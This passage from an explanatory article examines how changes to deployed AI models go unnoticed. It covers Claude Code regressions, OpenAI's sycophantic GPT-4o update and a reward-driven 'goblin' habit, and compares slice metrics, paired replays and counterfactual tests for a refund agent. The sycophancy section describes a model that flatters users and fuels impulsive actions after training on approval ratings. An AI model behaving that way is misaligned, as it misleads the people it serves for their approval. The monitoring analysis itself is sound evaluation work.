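Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on its production systems. Running them in production matters more for the misrouting, because if test requests go straight to a healthy server, adding test cases won't reveal the faulty ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who objected that the remedies relied on evaluations when ordinary software tests seemed to be missing. Picking the most likely fragment has a known right answer, so that step can be tested directly without statistics. But a simple test could also miss a bug that depends on batch size and on what ran just before. Anthropic also replaced the faulty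 operation with an exact one, which removed the need to detect that error.

### Three changes on three schedules

Six months later, complaints about Claude Code started again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes to the product around the model.

| Change | Active in 2026 | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those left on the default |
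| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Those using the new standing instructions |

The decision policy changed even though the models' weights and the interface through which other companies reach them did not. The letter-"x" probes that Chauvin and colleagues sent to model providers would not have detected the change.

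Anthropic knew from its tests that lower effort slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits for most tasks, and it told users about the new default in the product. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, called the setting a "sweet spot" for most users. People with difficult engineering work preferred a different trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change after they complained. The measured average was accurate, but it was a poor guide to choosing a default that also applied to the hardest tasks.

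The idle-session bug is the clearest case of a fault confined to one slice of sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour, because reprocessing a long conversation takes a lot of computation. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

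The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic staff. An evaluation that runs each task without a break contains no idle sessions, so a fault in those sessions can't affect its score. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

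For the third change, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing found no regression. During the investigation, staff removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that evaluation had or how many other evaluations it ran, so chance is hard to rule out, though the same drop in two models makes it less likely. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it was from 80% to 77%, detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,900 tasks for each version, or about 870 if both versions ran the same tasks and 10% of the results changed.

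An average normally conceals a fault by diluting it, but the overlap between these three faults also made them look like a single decline, which Anthropic describes as "broad, inconsistent degradation". The company began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor internal use initially reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

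The remedies from September 2025 hadn't prevented this. Continuous evaluations on production servers can catch a routing error, but not a bug that appears only after an hour's pause, or one that staff don't encounter because they use a different build. Anthropic now says that more of its staff will use the public version, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also get a trial period and a gradual release.

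A gradual release lets the company compare the old and new versions on the same days, but it also makes small groups of sessions even smaller. If 5% of sessions get the new version and 2% of those resume after an hour, only one session in 1,000 can show the bug.

### What users found in their own logs

Claude Code stores session records on the user's computer, and in spring 2026 some users analyzed theirs. Ben Vanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, had Claude examine 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo filed the analysis as a public bug report. The analysis measures how the agent worked rather than its results, by counting how often the agent read files before editing them.

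| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

A success rate can miss this kind of shift, just as it can miss a refund agent that stops checking eligibility. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the reported symptoms match the three causes Anthropic found. The dates fit less well, because the ratio had already fallen to 3.2 by the week of February 23, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. That drop was about three-quarters of the whole decline. Cherny's alternative explanation for that period is that Opus 4.6 arrived in February with a new default in which the model sets its own thinking length.

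Vanik's work had also changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and by early March was running five to ten or more across ten projects. New projects may need less reading per edit, which would lower the ratio even if the agent treated each kind of task as before. Vanik's analysis doesn't break the ratio down by project, so Kitagawa's method can't separate a change in the agent's behavior from a change in the mix of projects. The analysis also reports an 80-fold rise in requests from February to March, but that is probably too high because the February log appears to be missing requests. It has 1,498, while the edit counts imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to February 12 alone.

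Other parts of the analysis are weaker. Vanik wrote a script that stopped the agent from quitting early or disowning an error, and reports 173 interventions after March 8 and none before. But Vanik added each phrase to the script after a particular incident, so the script was fitted to the later period. The counts are also inconsistent, since the listed categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176.

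The analysis also links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this affected only the display, and that transcripts without visible reasoning could mislead an analyst into thinking the model had stopped reasoning. Vanik had tried to avoid this problem by estimating the length of hidden reasoning from the length of a signature stored with each block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 where both were visible. By this estimate, reasoning had shortened by about two-thirds by late February, and Cherny didn't dispute the figure. The evidence that the agent's habits changed is fairly strong, but it doesn't show which of the overlapping changes was responsible.

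*I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs* (recca0120, 2026) examined how long Anthropic kept processed prompts in its cache, where follow-up requests can reuse them cheaply. From April 9, requests from sub-agents, which the main agent starts for side tasks, were cached for only five minutes instead of an hour. The main agent's requests were unaffected. *12 More Days Scanned* (recca0120, 2026) reported that the pattern had held without exception for 17 days and 15,727 requests.

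The method had already passed a check by detecting an earlier increase in storage time that Anthropic had announced. Storage time is a recorded setting, so the user didn't have to judge quality. But it affects the cost of using the agent, and the logs contain no evidence that it changed the agent's decisions.

### When users like the change

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

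OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and no one has reported that the average hid a fall in any group's ratings. Ratings could rise among the people the model was treating worst, because a person who writes in anger may rate an agreeable answer highly. If a metric rewards the wrong behavior in every group, breaking it down further won't reveal the problem.

The training made this more likely, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal and judged A/B tests partly by the same kind of ratings. An update trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the test was a weak independent check. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Anthropic also found that its length limit hurt coding quality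 in combination with other instructions. Testing each change separately can miss such effects, so operators also have to test the version they will release.

Operators could measure the missing property directly with a counterfactual test. They could submit each plan for advice twice, once as an enthusiastic user and once as a doubtful one, and count how often the advice follows the user's opinion. For the refund agent, the shop could add "I know I'm entitled to this" to half of a set of otherwise identical claims. If that sentence raised the approval rate by one percentage point with the old version and by eight with the new one, the agent would have become more susceptible to pressure from customers, even if customer ratings had improved.

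After the release, OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let some users try updates early, and to block a release over behavioral concerns even when A/B tests look good.

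That last promise gives more authority to the testers' impressions. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by then, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate even with complete records.

### A habit that spread beyond its slice

The fourth incident was harmless, but it is the best quantified. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but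 this didn't look alarming because the word had been rare to begin with.

After GPT-5.4 brought another increase, OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Relative to all other responses, the rate was

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

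times as high. Slicing by personality gave OpenAI the lead it needed. The company then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favored the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, so an operator who concluded that the problem was limited to one small group would have been wrong. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit can spread when developers reuse the model's outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

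To see why the spread is easy to miss, suppose ChatGPT mentions goblins once per 1,000 responses on average. The Nerdy rate is then about 27 per 1,000 and the rate elsewhere about 0.34. If both double, the Nerdy rate rises by 27 and the other by 0.34, so an alarm set at one extra mention per 1,000 would go off for the Nerdy slice alone. Retiring the personality would also cut the overall rate by about two-thirds, and the habit could then nearly triple everywhere else before the total returned to its old level. To detect spread, an operator should therefore measure each slice's change relative to its own past rate and keep watching the other slices after fixing the worst one.

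OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction telling its coding agent, Codex, not to mention goblins. The instruction changes what users see but doesn't remove the habit the model learned.

### What engineers may inspect

Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it struggled to identify and reproduce the bugs partly because its internal controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect people who may have shared private code or medical details, but they also mean that engineers see mostly the cases people complained about, which can reveal a fault but not how common it is.

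Some tools let operators study conversations without reading them. Anthropic Insights, for example, groups conversations and returns only a description of each group and the number of conversations in it. Such counts can show that complaints about forgetfulness have doubled, but an engineer still needs an example to reproduce the bug. Anthropic also used a privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes that spring's faults. The study was about how people use the product, so it doesn't show whether such an analysis would have found the faults.

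Privacy only partly explains why operators missed these problems. Operators can break down their metrics by server, length of pause or software version without reading any messages, and they can count how often an agent edits a file it hasn't read. Each request shortened by the idle-session bug also missed the cache, which added to computing costs. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Comparing cache misses in resumed and uninterrupted sessions might have exposed the bug without any judgment of quality.

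### Incidents nobody noticed, and the benefit of hindsight

These four incidents can't show how often hidden drift occurs, because they are the ones people noticed and companies chose to explain. Anyone who reads the answers can see strange characters, flattery and goblins, but a customer who gets a plausible refusal has no answer from the earlier version to compare it with. InfoQ quotes a user who says that when coding agents run in automated workflows, nobody sees the quality fall until the error surfaces several tasks later.

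Anthropic has reported that when it searched its models' test records for cybersecurity incidents, it missed a set of transcripts. In August 2026, staff found that those transcripts contained an incident from January.

Both companies also have enormous numbers of users, some of whom post detailed complaints or analyze their own logs. A company with 100 Portuguese claims a week can't count on getting such reports. Complaints are also unreliable by themselves. Anthropic's engineering advice describes teams that hear an agent "feels worse" and, without evaluations, can't distinguish a real regression from noise. Nobody has published how many waves of complaints turned out to have no cause.

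For each of these faults, we can now name a slice of the data that would probably have revealed it early, but only because we know what went wrong.

| Fault | Comparison that would probably have shown it | What the operator had to suspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Quality of answers by type of server | That requests could reach the wrong servers |
| Deleted reasoning | Sessions with and without an hour's pause | That a pause could affect later turns |
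| Sycophancy | Advice to users with opposite opinions | That approval and good advice had come apart |
| Goblins | Use of the word by personality | Which word to count |

Adding slices has little statistical downside, so an operator could include server type and idle time without a particular reason to suspect them. The operator would also need a way to measure quality within each slice, which is harder, and neither company has shown that it had a suitable one at the time.

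An independent monitor could have missed the problem too. The lower effort setting and the idle-session bug were both active on April 6, 2026. That day, the user StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that a public performance tracker for Claude Code still showed a normal status. If such a tracker ran 50 tasks a day with a success rate of 80%, chance alone would typically move its daily score by almost six points. It would also trigger the idle-session bug only if it left some sessions idle for an hour.

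Anthropic's test of a remedy has the same limitation. The company ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the trouble. With enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. But Anthropic already knew those changes contained a fault, and it doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

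## One hidden change examined with all three approaches

Those incidents each involved a different fault, so this section compares the three approaches on a single fault in the refund agent. Before its update, the agent approved 60% of all claims. It now approves 65% of English claims and 40% of claims in other languages, but its overall approval rate is still 60%. All figures for the shop are illustrative.

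### Approval rates by language

The shop receives 2,000 claims a week in other languages, or about 286 a day. If it compares one day before the update with one day after it, the difference in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.40}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.24}{286} + \dfrac{0.24}{286}}} \approx 4.9$$

A team that tests 1,000 slices and corrects for multiple tests needs a z score of 4.06 to raise an alarm. At that threshold, a single day of claims has about an 80% chance of raising one, while the total would do so only by chance.

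This speed depends on how the shop groups its claims. If it tracks 20 languages separately, each with 100 claims a week, the typical z score for one language is 2.9 after a week and 4.1 after two. If it doesn't record language, and languages are spread evenly across its other slices, every slice stays at 60%.

The alarm can also go off when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose an agent has always approved 70% of claims with a photograph and 30% of those without, and three-quarters of customers in every language attach one. If that share falls to 25% among customers who write in other languages and rises to 87.5% among English speakers, the approval rates become 40% and 65%. This produces the same slice figures and z score as before, although the agent's decision policy hasn't drifted.

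*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers tests for a similar problem with accuracy. The tests distinguish a change in the cases from a change in the outcomes of similar cases, and look for either one within subgroups. They rely on recorded properties, so the shop would need to log whether each claim has a photograph.

### Replaying 500 claims

Each new refusal may look reasonable on its own, so reading them one at a time would reveal little. The per-decision check therefore has to be a paired replay. A random sample of 500 stored claims contains about 400 in English and 100 in other languages.

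| Claims | Number | Approved by old version | Approved by new version | Fewest decisions that changed | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 400 | 240 | 260 | 20 | 0.000002 |
| Other languages | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.000002 |
| All | 500 | 300 | 300 | 40 | 1 |

The p-values assume that no decisions changed beyond this minimum. Among the 100 claims in other languages, all 20 changes go from approval to refusal. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all 20 going the same way would be $2 \times 0.5^{20}$. Over all 500 claims, the 20 new refusals and 20 new approvals cancel out, so the test does not detect the change.

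Churn reveals the change without any information about language. At least 40 of the 500 decisions (8%) changed, and a noise floor of 2% would account for only about 10 of them. The shop would still have to work out what the changed claims have in common. The method also needs enough affected claims in the sample. If only Portuguese claims were affected, a random sample of 500 would include about five of them, and the one that changed would be indistinguishable from noise.

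### If the agent is noisier

A 2% noise floor is similar to what Kübler and colleagues saw when they changed only the hardware, but agents can vary much more between runs. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had six models handle 16 invented patient cases several times each. Two runs of the same model disagreed on 2.5% to 23.7% of decisions, depending on the model. The main model averaged 8.7%, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that last decision, which may explain some of the disagreement. A refund agent told only to watch for "suspicious" claims could be inconsistent for the same reason.

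With a floor of 8.7%, noise alone would change about 43 of the 500 decisions. The update would add to that number, but possibly by very little. If $p$ is the probability that a version approves a given claim and $f$ is how often two runs of that version disagree on it, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

$$\text{expected churn} = \frac{f_{\text{old}} + f_{\text{new}}}{2} + (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})^2$$

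Because the change in probability is squared, the same fall in approvals can produce very different churn. Here are two ways for approvals to fall from 60 to 40 among the 100 claims.

| What happens to the claims | Noise floor | Churn | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 go from certain approval to certain refusal | 0% | 20% | 0.000002 |
| Every claim goes from a 60% to a 40% chance of approval | 48% | 52% | about 0.008 |

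In the lower row, churn exceeds the floor by only four points, a difference too small to detect with 100 claims. McNemar's test still detects the fall, but only because these claims are tested separately from the English ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that churn no higher than the floor doesn't prove that nothing changed.

Running each version more than once shows how often its answers vary when nothing has changed, and this noise can be subtracted from the difference between versions. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) applies this method to a system that looks up documents before answering. The model and prompt stayed the same, but the document collection grew to seven times as many sections. On 400 questions, answers from before and after the expansion differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. Answers from the same version differed 10.9% of the time, so the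 expansion accounted for about 10 percentage points. A single run of each version would have made the effect look about twice as large. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

### The same claims in two languages

For the counterfactual test, the shop has 200 non-English customer claims translated into English, then submits each original and its translation to both versions of the agent. The results depend on what drives the change.

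| What the new version reacts to | Old version, original / English | New version, original / English |
|---|---|---|
| The language itself | 120 / 120 approved | 80 / 130 approved |
| Something that goes with language, such as a missing photograph | 120 / 120 approved | 80 / 80 approved |

The figure of 130 is based on the assumption that the translated claims are otherwise like ordinary English ones. In the upper row, the gap between the two texts grows from zero to 25 points, which is the whole difference between the groups. In the lower row there is no gap, but the agent has still drifted. A shop that looked only at the new version's 80 and 80 might wrongly approve the update.

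A translator who also corrects a customer's grammar could produce a gap that has nothing to do with Portuguese. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the model Gemma 3 12B favored loan applications in fluent English over the same applications with language errors by 3.5 points. Its reasoning included a mention of the applicant's English in only 1% of cases. To check for this effect, the shop could also submit the customer's text in the original language with the errors corrected.

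Rewording alone can change decisions too. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tests how models resolve complaints written in different styles, using repeated runs and independent rewrites in the same style as controls. With these controls, the styles differed by no more than half a percentage point in how often the models awarded money. The shop could add a similar control by having some claims reworded without translating them. Rewording might change many decisions, but it would be unlikely to produce a net increase of 50 approvals.

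The shop should count changed decisions here as well, since opposite effects of language can cancel out. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) gave four models 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the languages, and the largest gap was 2.5 points. But each model got 14% to 20% of the questions right in only one language. Some of that is probably noise, because each model answered each version only once.

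Their check on the translations would also work for the shop. A faulty translation should affect several models alike, so they looked for questions where at least three of the four models did better in the same language, and found only five.

### Where each approach fails

The comparison gives different results for other kinds of change. Except where noted, the table assumes that the shop records language and that its counterfactual test edits only language.

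| Situation | Approval rates by slice | Replay of stored claims | Same claims in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change described above | Finds it within a day or so, because the shop records language | Finds it, because churn is four times the noise floor | Finds it only if the agent reacts to language itself |
| Opposite changes along an unrecorded attribute | Misses it, because gains and losses cancel in every recorded slice | Finds it, because churn counts changes in any group | Misses it, because nobody knows which detail to edit |
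| Changed input mix, unchanged policy | May raise a false alarm, because the mix can shift within a slice | Correctly finds no drift, because both versions get the same claims | Correctly finds no drift, if both versions get the same pairs |
| Change only in long or resumed sessions | Finds it if the shop records session length and pauses | Misses it if each claim starts a new session, because the fault never occurs | Misses it for the same reason, unless the edit is the pause itself |

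Suppose half of all customers describe the damage vaguely, and this attribute isn't recorded. The update lowers their approval rate from 60% to 50% and raises everyone else's from 60% to 70%. If vague descriptions are equally common in every language, the approval rate for each language stays the same. A replay of 500 claims would show at least 50 changed decisions.

When the attribute is missing, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) groups cases by similarity and treats the groups as slices. This works less well if the groups match the attribute only loosely. If vague descriptions make up 70% of one group and 30% of the other, the approval rates become 56% and 64%. Each rate has moved four points instead of ten, so the shop needs about six times as many claims to detect the change.

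*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) instead forms groups from an agent's logs. It groups programming tasks on which the old version behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. A group with few old failures leaves little room for improvements to offset new failures. CASPER then runs a few tasks from each group through the new version and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. This ranking found affected groups better than a random order did, but the study covered only software repair, where tests can check whether an answer is right.

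Simple replays are especially likely to miss faults in resumed sessions. Ning and Li asked every question in a fresh session, so a bug like the one that deleted Claude Code's reasoning after an hour's pause couldn't have appeared. To catch one with replays, the shop would have to store whole conversations and recreate the pauses. Checking live slices may be easier. If 5% of claims resume after a pause and their approval rate falls from 60% to 40%, the z score passes 4.06 after about three days.

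### What each approach requires

| | Approval rates by slice | Replay of 500 claims | 200 claims in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | None | None to find the change; about 40 to judge it | None to find the gap |
| Old version | Only its past approval rates | The version itself or its saved decisions | The version itself or its saved decisions |
| Personal data | An attribute for every customer | Full text and records of 500 claims | Full text of 200 claims, or invented ones |
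| Extra runs of the agent | None | 1,500, including 500 to measure noise | 800 |

Bhardwaj paid $227 for 7,605 short test runs, about three cents each, but assumes that a complex task on a leading model would cost $5 to $15. The replay would cost about $45 at the lower price and $7,500 to $22,500 at the higher ones. The language test would cost about $24 or $4,000 to $12,000, plus the cost of the translations. A shop could save money by running these tests only after its own edits, or when a cheap probe, such as the one by Chauvin and colleagues, detects a possible change in the model.

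Keeping access to the old version may be harder than paying for it. *Auditing a Moving Target* examined the policies and contracts of six companies that serve models and found no contract that guarantees a stable model. The companies say they give between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months in their documentation, but each gave three months' notice for a model in the study. The dated GPT-4.1 that the audit tested a year apart will shut down on January 14, 2027. The shop should therefore save the old version's decisions on both sets of claims, including the translations, while that version is still available.

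The shop needs the right answers to decide whether the change did harm, though not to find it. An employee would have to review the 40 changed decisions, half of them in other languages. A judge model could help, though perhaps least with the decisions in other languages, where the shop needs it most. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that a judge model's labels differed from people's by more than 5% in six of ten languages.

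Slices also depend on what the shop may lawfully record. A customer's messages show their language but not necessarily their ethnicity or a disability, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data protection law may prevent an operator from collecting such attributes. A counterfactual test can instead state the attribute in an invented claim, but the agent may recognize that it is being tested.

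### Studies that compare the approaches

No published study appears to have run all three approaches on the same drift. Evaluations of monitoring are scarce in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report tests in live production.

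The existing comparisons are partial. Giobergia and colleagues tested a slice monitor against detectors that use only the total, but not against a replay. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) comes closer to comparing slices with individual decisions. It retrained models on nine chemistry datasets and found that 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions differed between two retrainings, a larger change than in any summary measure. One of those measures, recall, is accuracy within a single slice, the cases whose right answer is "yes". On one dataset, recall moved by 10.5 points, two to three times as much as overall accuracy, while 13.3% of predictions changed. Recall therefore showed much of the change that overall accuracy concealed. But these were routine retrainings without a known fault, so they can't show how often either approach would miss one.

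Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, compared counterfactual tests with group membership for finding unfair decisions in census data. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the counterfactual test ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, while a review based on group membership found 6%. However, Barach defined harmed people as those whose rejection would change in the same counterfactual test, so the comparison favored that method. The study also examined one model at one time, with no drift.

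*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) combines two approaches rather than comparing them. It runs an updated model and a frozen one on the same labeled cases, then compares the gap between two groups under each. Its simulations show that if the auditor records only the size of the gap, and not which group is ahead, chance differences cannot cancel out, so a true gap of zero looks positive on average. In the replay of 400 English claims and 100 others, the old version's true gap is zero, but its measured size would average about 4 points, so the rise to 25 points would look like a rise of about 21.

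The choice of statistical method can also change the verdict. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu compared two standard ways of computing a confidence interval from the same resampled data. Switching from one to the other raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, including 13 verdicts that a gap had shrunk when it hadn't.
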